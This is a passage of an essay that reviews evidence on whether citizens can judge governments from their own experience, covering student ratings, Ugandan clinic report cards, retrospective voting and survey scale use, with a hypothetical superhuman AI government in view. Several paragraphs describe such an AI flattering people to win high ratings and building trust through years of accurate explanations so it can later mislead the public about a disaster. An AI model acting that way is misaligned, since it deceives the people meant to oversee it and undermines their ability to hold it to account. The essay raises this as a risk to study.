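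After each class, students said how much they felt they had learned and took a 12-question test. Those who had worked on the problems themselves scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than the lecture group, enough to put their average student ahead of about two-thirds of it. But they felt they had learned less, by 0.56 standard deviations. Students also said they would rather have all their physics classes taught as lectures.

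The researchers think the students took the effort of solving problems as a sign that they were learning badly, and the smoothness of the lecture as a sign that they were learning well. They warn that a star lecturer could make students feel they were learning so much that they would prefer lectures to a method that taught them more. They also think students can discover the value of the harder method over a semester, particularly if the instructor explains it early.

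*Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, a survey of college courses, found a similar pattern. In courses with little group activity, 77% of students felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in courses with a lot of it. This is weaker evidence than the Harvard experiment because the courses may have differed in other ways.

Medical students reacted differently. In a randomised trial, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, they felt they had learned more from active classes than from lectures. They already had at least a bachelor's degree and a year of medical school, and the researchers suggest that such advanced students may be better judges of their own learning. If so, people judge experts better as their own knowledge grows. But if that were the reason, students with better academic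 records might also have answered differently from the rest, and they did not. The medical students' reaction may instead be due to the subject matter.

### Report cards for Ugandan clinics

Patients and students in these studies could do little more than fill in a form. In Uganda, Björkman and Svensson tried to give clinic users some influence over the people who treated them. Their trial, published in 2009 as *Power to the People*, covered 50 rural health centres. Villagers near some of the centres received information about their own centre's performance, with figures for other communities, and met to discuss it.

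According to VoxDev's *Does bottom-up accountability work?*, deaths among children under five fell by 33% where this happened. An earlier version of the study, summarised by the research centre GSDRC, found that people used outpatient services 16% more and that the programme may have prevented about 550 child deaths in its first year.

The villagers needed the report cards because their own experience was not enough to judge their clinic. They already knew how long they waited and how the nurse spoke to them, but they learned from the cards how other clinics were doing. People lack that information when they try to compare their situation with what was possible.

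Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026), in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, tested the same idea on a larger scale. They modelled their programme closely on the earlier one and followed 187 health centres and 7,288 households. Facilitators presented each centre's results beside the district average, then helped villagers and staff agree on improvements. Twenty months after the programme began, treatment quality had risen by 0.070 standard deviations and patient satisfaction by 0.077. Researchers conventionally call even 0.2 a weak effect. Child deaths, children's growth and use of the clinics did not measurably change.

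Patients in the programme were slightly more likely to have been examined in private and to have had their diagnosis explained clearly. Their clinics were 5.9 percentage points less likely to have run out of key drugs. Patients' satisfaction rose, although children's health stayed the same. Patients may have noticed the improvements in care, but Raffler and colleagues also mention that people sometimes report more satisfaction simply because somebody has consulted them.

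Parents probably could not have judged the effect on child deaths from their own lives. When the second trial began, about 59 in every 1,000 Ugandan children died before age five. If a better clinic had cut that rate by a third, it would have saved about 20 children in every 1,000, and no parent could have known whether their child was one of them.

Villagers could judge some other things well. People who avoided government clinics complained of missing drugs, long waits and rude staff, and the average wait was in fact 104 minutes. In the survey, 88% of households said an important reason for poor service was that health workers sold clinic drugs privately, and such theft was a well-known problem. Yet 68% of patients said they were satisfied with their latest visit, perhaps because they expected little, although unannounced visitors found only 29% of clinic staff at work.

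Raffler and colleagues found no sign that villagers put more pressure on the staff. Fewer than 20% of households in those villages had heard of the meetings. A villager who finds the medicine cupboard empty cannot easily tell whether a nurse stole the drugs or the government never sent them, and would have no power to punish the nurse anyway. The effect on treatment quality was nearly twice as large where local government officials came to the meetings. The researchers did not assign officials at random, so something else about those places may explain the difference, but health workers had good reason to worry more about people who could discipline them.

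The first trial probably did so much better because its villages were worse off to begin with. Uganda's child death rate was 117 per 1,000 when it started, about twice the later figure. A similar programme in Sierra Leone, where the rate was 145, also reduced child deaths and raised satisfaction. Treatment there did not measurably improve, and the gains apparently came from more people going to the clinics. In the second Ugandan trial, child deaths fell in the areas where they had been most common. Raffler and colleagues treat these patterns as suggestive. The patterns fit the evidence from famine, since outside information and public attention seem to help most when conditions are very bad and the remedy is simple.

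### A wider gap in ability

Users are best at judging the effects of a service that they feel directly and soon. Patients know whether the doctor listened, how long they waited and whether they are still in pain, and this would hardly change if the doctor were a superhuman AI. Citizens' complaints about such things could reveal that a superhuman government was careless, as patients' complaints do with hospitals.

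Users are poor judges of a service when its benefit comes later or is a reduction in risk, or when good service feels unpleasant at the time. The Harvard experiment is worrying because the students' feelings misled them about a class they had just sat through. A government that asked people to put up with something difficult for their own good might get worse ratings than one that kept them comfortable, and the difference would be no evidence about which was right.

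A beginner's judgment need not get worse as the expert gets cleverer. A student who can't tell good physics teaching from bad is in the same position whether the lecturer is a professor or a superhuman AI. But people who know something about a subject can now judge others' work in it. A medical student may recognise a useful class, and a professor can mark another professor's exam. Under a superhuman government, even the experts would be beginners, and nobody would know enough to make such judgments.

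A more capable expert could also be much better at seeming good. Fluent lecturers and attentive doctors already earn high ratings partly for their manner, which may not reflect the quality of their work. An AI that knew what each person found reassuring could earn high ratings almost regardless of how well it did its job. Companies already face this problem when they train chatbots on users' approval.

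People could count deaths or compare exam results without understanding the AI's reasoning. Carrell and West did not need to know why one calculus professor prepared students better than another. Independent researchers could judge a superhuman government the same way if they controlled the records and had something to compare it with. The Air Force Academy had many professors and Uganda had many clinics, but a single government ruling everyone would leave no comparison group unless it agreed to try different policies in different places.

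## Voters who blame or reward governments for events outside their control

Voters in national elections have no comparison group, because they live under one government at a time. They can still vote on how life has gone under it, which is called retrospective voting. This works as a check only if votes follow how people's lives go and voters can work out which changes the government caused. Votes do follow people's lives to some extent, but voters often credit or blame a government for things it had nothing to do with.

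### Life satisfaction and the vote

Since the 1970s the European Commission has regularly measured life satisfaction by asking about 1,000 people in each member country whether they are very, fairly, not very or not at all satisfied with the life they lead. In *Happiness and Voting*, Ward (2020) compared the answers with the results of four decades of European general elections and found that they strongly predicted how well governing parties did.

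Ward's *Is Happiness a Predictor of Election Results?* (2015), an earlier version of the work, covered 134 elections in 15 countries. Ward used each country's average satisfaction in the last survey before the election, usually about four months earlier. When satisfaction rose by one standard deviation, the governing parties' share of the vote rose by about 8.5 percentage points. After he accounted for growth, unemployment and inflation, the figure was 6.6 points, compared with 3.5 for a similar rise in economic growth. Satisfaction in the year after an election had no clear link with the result, which makes the pattern less likely to be an accident of the data.

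Election results depend on much besides voters' life satisfaction. In *Happiness and Voting Behavior*, Ward (2019) estimated that satisfaction alone explained about 9% of the variation in governing parties' results within countries, and economic growth about 6.5%.

Ward's explanation is very close to the own-experience test, since he argues that voters can observe their own satisfaction with almost no effort. In the model he borrows, a good politician always makes voters' lives go well. A bad politician would rather do something else, but may behave well in the first term to win a second. If voters' lives go badly, they can be sure the politician is bad. If their lives go well, they should think better of the politician, but how much better depends on the share of bad politicians who behave well to keep office. For example, if half of politicians are bad and 60% of those behave well, a good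 first term raises the chance that the politician is good from 50% to only 62.5%.

The model leaves out luck. Only the politician's choice affects how the voters' lives go, so they never have to work out what caused a change in their lives. Ward does not claim that real life is like this, and in the 2019 review he treats it as an open question whether voters separate what the government caused from what it didn't.

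He also found that voters had short memories, since changes in satisfaction over the final year predicted results better than changes over the whole term. A fall in satisfaction in the election year reduced the vote for governing parties, while a rise did not measurably help them.

### Content at home and unhappy with the country

Americans are far more satisfied with their own lives than with the direction of their country, which would be surprising if they judged their government mainly by their own lives. In January 2026, 78% were satisfied with their personal lives, according to Gallup's *Satisfaction With Personal Life*. In November, only 18% were satisfied with the direction of the country, according to Brenan (2026), *U.S. Satisfaction Drops to 18% as Republicans' Mood Sours*.

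Opinions about money show the same gap. In the Federal Reserve's *Overall Financial Well-Being*, based on a survey in October 2025, 73% of adults said they were at least doing okay financially. About 45% rated their local economy good or excellent, but only about a quarter gave the national economy that rating. Between 2019 and 2025, the share who said they were at least doing okay fell by two percentage points, while the share with a good opinion of the national economy fell by about half.

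Party loyalty explains part of the gap. Republicans' satisfaction with the country's direction dropped from 55% in October 2026 to 39% in November, just after their party lost the midterm elections, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Satisfaction With Country’s Direction Falls to 18% in Gallup Poll* (2026). It is unlikely that so many Republicans' own lives got worse within a month. In January 2026, 80% of Democrats were satisfied with their personal lives and 3% with the country's direction, according to Brookings' *Historic polarization and historic lows in satisfaction with government, quality of life*.

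A defender of the own-experience test could point out a real decline that the 78% figure doesn't show. Gallup found that 65% of Americans were *very* satisfied with their personal lives in January 2020, but only 43% were in January 2026. People may also rate the country badly because they know that others are struggling, and Sen's explanation of famine prevention depends on people judging in this way.

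But politics also affects what people say about their own lives. In the Brookings figures, 88% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats were satisfied with their overall quality of life, and such answers tend to improve when a person's own party holds the White House. This is a problem for Ward's finding too. If people feel better when their party governs, some of the link between satisfaction and support for the government exists because politics affects happiness.

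### Widowhood and support for the government

*Happy Voters* (Liberini, Proto and Redoano, 2013) used a survey that interviewed the same British people every year, comparing each person's answers over time for 4,882 people. People who became satisfied with their lives were 1.6 percentage points more likely to support the governing party, even after the researchers accounted for their finances. A 10% rise in family income added only about 0.18 points. The effect of satisfaction was larger, at 2.4 points, among people who felt close to no party and so could not have been happy because their party was in power.

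These effects are much smaller than Ward's. If every dissatisfied person in Britain became satisfied, support for the government among them would rise by about 1.6 points, whereas Ward found a rise of 6.6 to 8.5 points from a fairly ordinary change in a national average. So people voting on their own satisfaction can explain only a small part of his result. The rest may come from economic troubles missing from the official figures, or from voters' concern for other people's lives. Individual answers are also noisy, which would make the effect on individuals look smaller than it is.

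Liberini and her colleagues then looked at people whose husband or wife had died. Losing a spouse makes people much less satisfied with life for a while, and a government can seldom do anything about it. They matched 230 widowed people with 230 others who had been similarly likely to lose a spouse but had not. In the two years after the death, the widowed were about 8 points less likely to support the governing party. The drop was clear among women, whose satisfaction also fell further, but the effect among men was too small to distinguish from zero. Both satisfaction and support had recovered after about three years.

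Some widowed people might have had good reason to blame the government, for instance if a hospital had failed their spouse. To test this, the researchers looked at the change of government in 1997, when Labour replaced the Conservatives. A woman whose husband had died because of Conservative health policy would have no reason to blame Labour. Yet the researchers found no sign that widowed people were more lenient towards the new government. They also found no difference between widowed people who had been the main earner and those who had depended on their spouse's income, so lost income does not seem to explain the reaction.

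The recovery after three years also suggests that people learned nothing about the government. Someone who had learned from a bereavement that the health service was badly run would still know it three years later. But the sample was small, particularly for the test on the change of government, and the researchers asked people how they would vote, not how they had voted.

The practical effect on Labour and the Conservatives was negligible. Only a small share of the electorate is recently widowed, and that share changes little from year to year, so every government loses a few votes because of bereavement.

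### Sharks in New Jersey

Political scientists have also looked for misattribution by studying misfortunes that hit many voters at once. The best-known case is four fatal shark attacks in New Jersey in the summer of 1916, a few months before President Woodrow Wilson stood for re-election. In *Blind Retrospection*, Achen and Bartels (2004) argued that the attacks cost him votes. They estimated that his vote share in the four beach counties most dependent on tourism was about three percentage points lower than expected from results in the rest of the state.

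They also studied droughts and wet spells across the twentieth century and found that voters usually punished the president's party for them. They estimated that 2.8 million Americans voted against Al Gore in 2000 because their states had been too dry or too wet.

Achen and Bartels argue that people punish a government for an act of God if they hear a believable story that links the event to the government. The story may blame the government for the event itself, but more often it blames the government for failing to put things right.

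Fowler and Hall (2016), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, checked the shark result in several ways. They collected all 97 fatal shark attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012 and compared the counties where they happened with others in the same state. They estimated that an attack lowered the governing party's vote by half a percentage point, but could not distinguish this effect from zero. In ten versions of this test, the estimated effect on the president's party was negative in six and positive in four.

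Fowler and Hall's most damaging test compared coastal with inland counties, as Achen and Bartels had, but in nearly 600 cases where no shark attack had happened. In 32% of them, the difference was at least as large as the one in New Jersey. Coastal and inland counties evidently differ this much fairly often, for many reasons, so a three-point gap in one election is weak evidence that sharks were responsible.

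In *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, Achen and Bartels (2018) replied that they had never claimed that shark attacks in general affect elections. They said the 1916 attacks were special because resorts lost most of their customers at the height of the season, with 75% of rooms empty, and because people openly blamed Wilson for not solving the problem. Most other attacks had neither effect, so Achen and Bartels would not expect voters to react to those. They also defended their choice of counties, arguing that Fowler and Hall had made the effect a third smaller by counting coastal counties with hardly any beach tourism, one of them known mainly for its docks.

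They responded to the comparisons without shark attacks by saying that everyone knows coastal counties differ from inland ones, and that their critics had not named any other cause for the swing in New Jersey. This is the weakest part of the reply, because something else could have shifted the vote in the beach counties in 1916 even if nobody knows what it was. Scholars are still studying the case, and a journal article on the attacks and tourism, *Beaches or Boarding?*, appeared in 2026.

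Achen and Bartels are more convincing when they say that sharks were only an example. Fowler and Hall showed that few irrelevant events affect elections. The number of elections that some irrelevant event affects matters more for judging democracy, and that number could be large even if most such events have no effect. Fowler and Hall did not examine the results on drought, which cover a century and far more voters than the shark results.

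### Football, lotteries and the price of copper

Healy, Malhotra and Mo reported in 2010 that a win for the local college football team in the ten days before an election gave the governing party an extra 1.6 percentage points of the vote. If true, this would be an almost pure case of misattribution, since presidents have no control over football results.

Fowler and Montagnes reexamined the data in 2015 and concluded that the apparent effect of college football results on elections was probably due to chance. The effect appeared to be stronger in counties where people were less interested in college football, and professional football, which has more fans, had no effect. Malhotra, Mo and other researchers later repeated the test on new data, registering their method in advance so that they could not adjust it to suit the results. Fowler and Montagnes disputed what the new results showed.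 The football finding is too doubtful to use as evidence that voters reward governments for events outside their control.

The Spanish Christmas lottery is a much better test, because the winning numbers are drawn at random and the prizes often go to many people in one place. Bagues and Esteve-Volart (2016) found that the governing party received significantly more votes in provinces that had won. People there were right that their lives had improved, but the government had not caused the improvement.

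Whole countries can make similar mistakes. The political scientists Daniela Campello and Cesar Zucco studied Latin American countries that export raw materials and depend on foreign capital. Their economies do well when commodity prices are high and American interest rates are low, neither of which their presidents control. Campello and Zucco found that these two factors did a good deal to predict how popular presidents were and whether they or their parties kept office. Voters may therefore see a president who takes office just before the price of copper or soya rises as an excellent manager, and an equally good one voted out in a slump as a failure.

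The economist Justin Wolfers found that voters in the United States held state governors responsible for economic ups and downs that the governors had not caused.

These findings on economic luck are less surprising than those on sharks and football, since voters are widely known to care about the economy. They matter more, though, because the economy affects nearly every voter in every election.

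### Why a larger electorate does not help

In a large electorate, voters' errors cancel out only if they are independent, and luck often affects many voters at once. Even a small amount of shared luck makes the electorate's judgment much less accurate.

Suppose each voter rates the government from 0 to 100, and luck typically pushes a rating about 10 points above or below what the government deserves. If each voter's luck is independent of everyone else's, the typical error in the average rating is 10 divided by the square root of the number of voters. With 100 voters that is 1 point, and with a million it is a hundredth of a point.

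Now suppose that part of the luck is shared, because a drought or a fall in export prices hits everyone together. Let the shared part account for a tenth of the variance, the usual measure of how widely the ratings scatter. With *n* voters, the typical error in the average becomes

10 × √(0.1 + 0.9 ÷ *n*)

As *n* grows, the second term shrinks to almost nothing, but the 0.1 stays.

| Number of voters | Typical error if all luck is separate | Typical error if a tenth of the variance is shared |
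|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points | 10 points |
| 100 | 1 point | 3.3 points |
| 10,000 | 0.1 points | 3.2 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 points | 3.2 points |

Suppose voters keep any government with an average rating above 50, and the present one deserves 52. If each voter's luck were independent, a million voters would almost never make a mistake. If a tenth of the variance in ratings came from luck that all voters share, and that luck followed a bell curve, they would wrongly dismiss the government in about one election in four. They would wrongly keep a government that deserved 48 about as often. Adding another hundred million voters would barely change these error rates.

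Bereavement, as among the widowed people in Britain, is mostly separate luck, while a boom in a commodity such as copper is luck that many voters share. Pooling many imperfect judges, as Aristotle recommended, corrects for separate luck much better than for shared luck.

Voters could in principle average out shared luck, since good and bad years alternate, but only if they gave earlier years enough weight. Ward's result on election years suggests that they don't. They could also compare their country with its neighbours. If every copper exporter is in recession, a recession in one of them is no evidence against its president. That comparison requires information that people cannot get from their own lives.

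### When it makes sense to punish a government for a drought

These reactions may not all be mistakes. Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg argued in *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2018) that sensible voters may react to events that no government controls, because such events can reveal how good the government is. A drought, for example, can show whether the government maintained the reservoirs.

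Suppose voters elected their government because they thought it had a 70% chance of being competent, and they give an untried rival only a 50% chance. In an ordinary year they learn nothing new and re-elect the government. In a drought, relief succeeds 80% of the time under a competent government and 40% under an incompetent one.

If relief fails, the chance that the government is competent drops to

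(0.7 × 0.2) ÷ (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.14 ÷ 0.32 = about 44%

Voters now prefer the rival. If relief succeeds, the chance rises to about 82%, but the government would have won anyway. The voters dismiss the government in 32% of droughts and never in ordinary years. A researcher who compared drought years with ordinary years would conclude that droughts make governments lose elections, although every voter knew that the government had not caused the drought and reasoned about it perfectly.

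Evidence that droughts hurt governments at the polls does not by itself show that voters are irrational, which weakens Achen and Bartels's best remaining result. They say that voters often blame a government for its response to an event rather than for the event itself. Voters might even have learned something from the shark attacks about how Wilson dealt with emergencies, though it is unclear what a president could have done about sharks in 1916.

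This defence works less well for other cases. Winning the lottery gives a voter no information about the government's competence. Liberini and her colleagues make the same point about widowhood, because an informed voter would have no reason to forgive the government when the grief passed. A commodity boom falls in between, since voters can see whether the president saves or wastes the money, but high prices alone are not evidence of competence.

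Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini, whom Liberini and colleagues cite, suggested that holding people responsible for things they didn't cause can still give them a reason to try harder. A president who expects to be blamed for any recession, for example, has a reason to prepare for one. But the threat of blame is less useful if luck matters so much that preparing hardly improves the odds of staying in office. A president who will lose office when the copper price falls, however well they prepare, has little reason to save money for a recession.

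### A ruler that explains its own record

A superhuman government that managed most of the economy might make some misattribution less common, because it would be responsible for more of what happened to people. It might also protect people from much of the bad luck that confuses voters now, such as price shocks. But most of the remaining luck would affect many people at once.

A superhuman government's decisions might also work more slowly and through longer chains of causes. Suppose it changed how banks lend, and twelve years later a town had fewer small firms and its young people were moving away. They would notice that they could not find work at home, but none of them could trace this to a lending rule. Human economists sometimes can, with good data and luck. Where voters react mostly to the past year, a ruler would gain little from a reform that took twenty years to bring benefits,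 and might lose office over the harm it did early on.

Another problem with the argument that droughts are informative is that it relies on voters knowing how often a competent government delivers relief. People have a rough idea of this for human governments because they have seen many droughts, but they would have no such record for a superhuman one.

People might come to divide over rule by AI instead of by party. If American Democrats and Republicans can differ by 46 points on whether they are satisfied with their own quality of life, people who had welcomed the AI would probably report better lives than people who had opposed it, even if their lives were the same. Their reports would then partly reflect their earlier views of the AI.

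The greatest difference is who would explain the causes of events to the public. Achen and Bartels argued that voters punish a government when they accept a story in which it is responsible. In 1916 Wilson could not stop others from telling such a story. A superhuman government would know far more than anyone else about the causes of a recession, and most people would reasonably turn to it for an explanation. If it were honest, it could correct many of the mistakes described here. It could tell a widow that no hospital had failed her husband, or tell voters that half of last year's growth was luck.

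A superhuman AI government would have the same reason as any human politician to take credit for booms and blame slumps on something else, and it would be much better at making this sound plausible. It would not have to lie often, because years of accurate explanations could build up the trust it needed to mislead people about one disaster. Citizens would still know how their own lives were going, but they would depend on the government they were supposed to be judging to tell them why.

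## Reported satisfaction after disability, rising income and poor health care

People's accounts of their lives can stay the same for years while their lives get much better or worse. The own-experience test, however, assumes that people notice how well their lives are going, even when they cannot tell why.

A woman who loses the use of her legs in an accident might rate her life 7 on a scale from 0 to 10 before the accident and 7 again five years later. Her feelings may have adapted, so that she is as happy as she was before. She may feel worse but use the scale differently, so that a 7 now stands for a harder life. Or she may have stopped wanting the things she can no longer do.

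These possibilities are easy to confuse because she would answer 7 in every case, even if the government's negligence had caused the accident. If her feelings have adapted, her answer is accurate, but it no longer reflects what happened to her. If her use of the scale has changed, her answer is misleading, but she may still know that her life was better before the accident. If her desires have shrunk, she may sincerely deny that she has lost much.

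### Lottery winners, accident victims and the unemployed

Hedonic adaptation is the return of felt happiness towards its earlier level after a lasting change for better or worse. The best-known evidence for it is a 1978 study by the psychologists Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. They questioned 22 winners of the Illinois state lottery, 29 people paralysed in accidents, and a comparison group of 22 others. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.0 on average, the comparison group at 3.8 and the paralysed people at 3.0.

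Brickman and his colleagues wrote only that the accident victims did not seem "nearly as unhappy as might have been expected". People often cite their study as proof that everyone gets over everything, but Prati and Senik (2026) point out in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* that Brickman and his colleagues did not conclude this. The average member of the comparison group was happier than about 78% of the paralysed people. The winners' small advantage may have been chance, but with so few people the researchers could easily have missed a modest real gain. The researchers also questioned each person only once, so nobody knows how happy these people had been before the accident or the win.

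*Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (Clark, Diener and colleagues, 2008) used much better data, from the first 20 years of a German survey that has asked the same people the same question about life satisfaction every year since 1984. It covered about 130,000 answers from people aged 16 to 60 and compared each person's answers before and after an event with their usual level. People recovered fully from divorce, the death of a spouse and being laid off, and the extra satisfaction that came with marriage or a new child also disappeared.

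Unemployment was the exception. Men who stayed out of work were still much less satisfied after five years. Women seemed to recover a little after four years, but very few of them had been unemployed for that long. People who lost a job but soon found another recovered.

People also adapt poorly to disability. In the German survey, 679 people acquired a long-term disability and answered questions for about seven years before and after it. A British survey added 272 cases. Life satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations and then hardly recovered. Oswald and Powdthavee (2007) estimated a larger recovery in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, with people regaining 30% to 50% of the lost well-being depending on the severity of the disability, but they called these figures illustrative.

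Partial adaptation makes the own-experience test less informative, but not useless. Suppose again that 90% of people are content under a good government and 30% under a bad one. Now suppose adaptation moves both figures 30% to 50% of the way towards their midpoint of 60%. Between 75% and 81% would then be content under the good government, and between 39% and 45% under the bad one. A contented citizen who started out undecided could be 62.5% to 67.5% sure that the government was good, compared with 75% if nobody adapted.

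Experience is a fairly reliable check on mass unemployment, because a government that put millions of people out of work could not count on them getting used to it. But a harm that most people get over within two or three years, as they get over a layoff, might no longer affect reported satisfaction by the next election.

### Rising incomes and flat answers

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin described what is now called the Easterlin paradox. At any given time, richer people report more satisfaction than poorer people, and people in richer countries report more than people in poorer ones. Yet when a country grows richer over several decades, average reported satisfaction hardly changes. If the paradox is real and the reports reflect how people feel, a government could double everyone's income without making them much happier.

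Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged the paradox in 2008. They found that satisfaction had generally risen as countries grew richer, by about as much as the gap in satisfaction between rich and poor countries would suggest. In Japan, often cited as an example of the paradox, the organisers of the main survey had changed the question several times, and satisfaction rose during the periods when the wording stayed the same. The United States remained an exception, where incomes rose greatly but happiness did not. Easterlin's defenders reply that the paradox concerns the long run, and that a rise over ten years may only reflect an economic upswing. According to Prati and Senik, the paradox holds today in most developed countries and in India and Bangladesh, but not in China or in Central and Eastern Europe.

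Prati and Senik accept that survey answers have stayed flat in many countries but doubt that feelings have. They used a question that asks people to imagine a ladder running from the worst possible life on step 0 to "the best possible life for you" on step 10, and to say which step they stand on. An American in 1959 and one in 2008 would have had very different ideas of the best possible life, so the same step need not mean the same thing for both.

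They write the relation between feeling and answer as

reported step = (felt satisfaction − *k*) ÷ *d*

Here *k* is how far the bottom of the ladder has moved up since the first survey, and *d* is how many times longer the ladder has become. At the start, *k* is 0 and *d* is 1, so someone whose felt satisfaction is 8 reports an 8. If the ladder becomes 10% longer, the same person reports a 7.3. If instead the whole ladder moves up by two steps, they report a 6. In both cases they feel as good as before but use a stricter scale.

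To estimate how much the ladder had moved, Prati and Senik compared two answers about the same year. In 1959 Americans put themselves on step 6.58 on average. Five years later Americans put themselves on step 6.81 and recalled being on step 5.92 five years before. The ratings people gave at the time therefore rose by 0.23 steps, while the later respondents' own comparison of the two years gives a rise of 0.89.

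Bad memory could explain some of the difference. To test this, Prati and Senik asked 1,647 Americans to rate their lives and, two weeks later, to recall how they had felt at the time of the first survey. The recalled ratings were 0.12 lower on average. After allowing for that, about half a step remains unexplained between 1959 and 1964, which Prati and Senik interpret as people starting to rate their lives more strictly.

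They repeated the comparison for every five years up to 2008. Reported satisfaction showed no clear trend within any period with comparable surveys, but corrected satisfaction rose to 2 to 2.5 times its 1959 level, while income per person almost tripled. If the only change was that the ladder became longer, the average American in 2008 would have stood at 17.2 on the 1959 ladder.

Easterlin had already offered another explanation for why people rate their own past low. He suggested that when people try to recall how satisfied they were, they think instead of how little money they had, and judge that amount by what they want today. An American in 1964 might have remembered living in a small flat with no car in 1959 and concluded that life then had been worse than it felt at the time.

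Prati and Senik admit that both accounts predict the same answers and that no one has yet separated them. Their best evidence is that corrected satisfaction follows events in people's lives more closely. Among 990 people in Britain, events such as promotion, paying off a debt or having a child explained about 3% of the changes in reported satisfaction and 10% or 11% of the changes in corrected satisfaction. Easterlin's account would also predict this, because someone who has just paid off a debt and infers from the debt that last year must have been miserable will show a large corrected gain. Prati and Senik conclude that nobody should believe either that Americans' happiness more than doubled or that it never changed, and that the truth probably lies in between.

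The more troubling results for the own-experience test come from years when life got worse. Ukrainians' average answer on the ladder was the same in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018. But their 2023 answers about where they had stood five years before implied that life had got worse by almost two steps. The survey also left out everyone who had died or fled abroad. In France, 2020 was one of the happiest years on record by people's current answers, although the country spent much of it in lockdown and corrected satisfaction fell. People had apparently lowered their idea of the best life available and so moved up the ladder without feeling any better.

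In both countries, a government judged by the average satisfaction answer would have passed, but it would have done much worse if judged by whether people thought life had got better or worse. Asking citizens to compare their lives with an earlier time therefore seems better than asking how satisfied they are, because they can apply a single standard to both times. But they can only compare with what they remember, not with what another government could have done.

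### Reported illness in Kerala and Bihar

People's standards affect how they report their health as well as their happiness. Sen (2002), in *Health*, distinguished the patient's "internal" view of their own health from the "external" view of a doctor or pathologist, and warned that surveys relying on the internal view can badly mislead. Kerala had the highest life expectancy of any Indian state, about 74 years, but also by far the highest rate of reported illness. Bihar, where people died much younger and had poor schools and hospitals, had one of the lowest rates of reported illness. Americans reported even more illness than Keralans did, disease by disease. Someone who trusted these answers would conclude that Bihar was healthier than Kerala and Kerala healthier than the United States.

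According to *Morbidity in India since 1944* (2022), reported illness has stayed far above the national average for decades in Kerala, Tamil Nadu, Punjab and some other states, and far below it in Bihar, Assam and Uttar Pradesh.

Sen's explanation is that people with little schooling or medical care come to see treatable complaints as a normal part of life. Some researchers think instead that Keralans really are ill more often. Sen said the gap also appears among people of the same age, so ageing cannot be the whole reason. But Kerala's good hospitals keep alive many people who would have died in Bihar, and some of them stay ill for years.

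Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009), in *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?*, tested Sen's idea by comparing individuals rather than states. If deprived people failed to notice illness, Indians with no education should report less of it than the most educated. In national surveys from 1995 to 2004, they reported more on every measure the researchers used. Poorly educated people therefore do notice a good deal of their ill health. This does not refute Sen's comparison of states, because uneducated Keralans might report more illness than educated ones while both groups report more than anyone in Bihar.

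Regional evidence gives Sen some support. Chen and Mahal's *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly* (2010) compared older people's ratings of their health with more objective signs of illness and disability, and found that region generally had a significant effect on how women perceived their health.

Jyani, Prinja and colleagues (2023), in *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?*, took a more direct approach by describing the same states of health to 2,311 adults in five Indian states, none of them Kerala or Bihar. For each state of health, respondents chose between living ten years in it and living a shorter time in perfect health. The interviewer shortened the healthy life until the respondent had no preference. Someone who has no preference between ten years with severe pain and six healthy years values a year with severe pain at 0.6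 of a healthy year.

Jyani and colleagues concluded that social position does not explain why some groups of Indians report more illness than others. Education and income had no clear effect, but age, religion and state of residence did. The effect of state of residence matters most for Kerala and Bihar, and it fits Sen's view better than their conclusion suggests. People who were ill also rated the same condition as worse than healthy people did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that sick people simply get used to illness.

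Another part of the explanation is that many diseases cannot be felt. In *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, Onur and Velamuri (2018) compared people's reports of high blood pressure and lung disease with their test results and found that people substantially underreported both. High blood pressure usually has no symptoms, so people learn that they have it only if somebody measures it. A villager in Bihar who says he is well may have ordinary standards of health but may never have had his blood pressure measured.

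Whether the reason is standards or missing tests, opening a clinic in a neglected district will probably increase the number of people who say they are ill, at least for a while. A government that opened none would hear fewer complaints, and so might pass the own-experience test more easily.

### Five people without clean water

In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) proposed a way to correct for people's different standards. Respondents rate both themselves and invented people, described in short *anchoring vignettes*, on the same scale. Because everyone rates the same invented people, differences in those ratings show how each respondent uses the scale.

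They tried this on political influence, asking people how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The five possible answers ran from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". Respondents then answered the same question about five people who lacked clean drinking water:

- Alison and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who has promised to deal with the problem and looks likely to win.
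- Imelda and her neighbours are collecting signatures for a petition to the political parties.
- Jane would like to vote for an opposition party that has promised to act, but the government is certain to win.
- Toshiro's local leaders could help but have said that industrial development comes first.
- Moses cannot vote, thinks nobody in the government cares, and suffers in silence.

Only the position of a respondent's own answer among their ratings of these five matters. Suppose a woman says that she has "little say" and that Moses has "no say at all", while a man says that he has "some say" and that Moses has "a lot of say". His answer about himself is higher than hers, but King and colleagues count her as having more influence because she rated herself above Moses and he rated himself below Moses. With five vignettes there are 11 possible positions, from below Moses to above Alison.

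In June 2002, King and colleagues questioned 430 people in two provinces of China and 551 in three provinces of Mexico. Mexicans had recently voted out a party that had ruled for decades, in an election that observers widely judged free and fair. Chinese citizens had never been able to vote out a ruling party. Yet the Chinese respondents said they had more say in government than the Mexicans did. The order reversed when the researchers compared people's ratings of themselves with their ratings of the characters in the vignettes. Of the Chinese respondents, 40% had rated their own say in government below that of Moses, one of those characters.

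The surveys were trial runs in a few provinces, so they are weak evidence about either country as a whole. The correction also depends on two assumptions. Respondents must use the answers the same way for themselves as for the invented people. They would not if, for example, they felt inferior to those people and set a higher bar for themselves. All respondents must also understand each story the same way. King and colleagues mention that some people might think a story is about personal connections instead of elections. That seems a risk in China, where few respondents could have seen an opposition candidate defeat a sitting representative. But the reversal is so large that misreading is unlikely to explain all of it.

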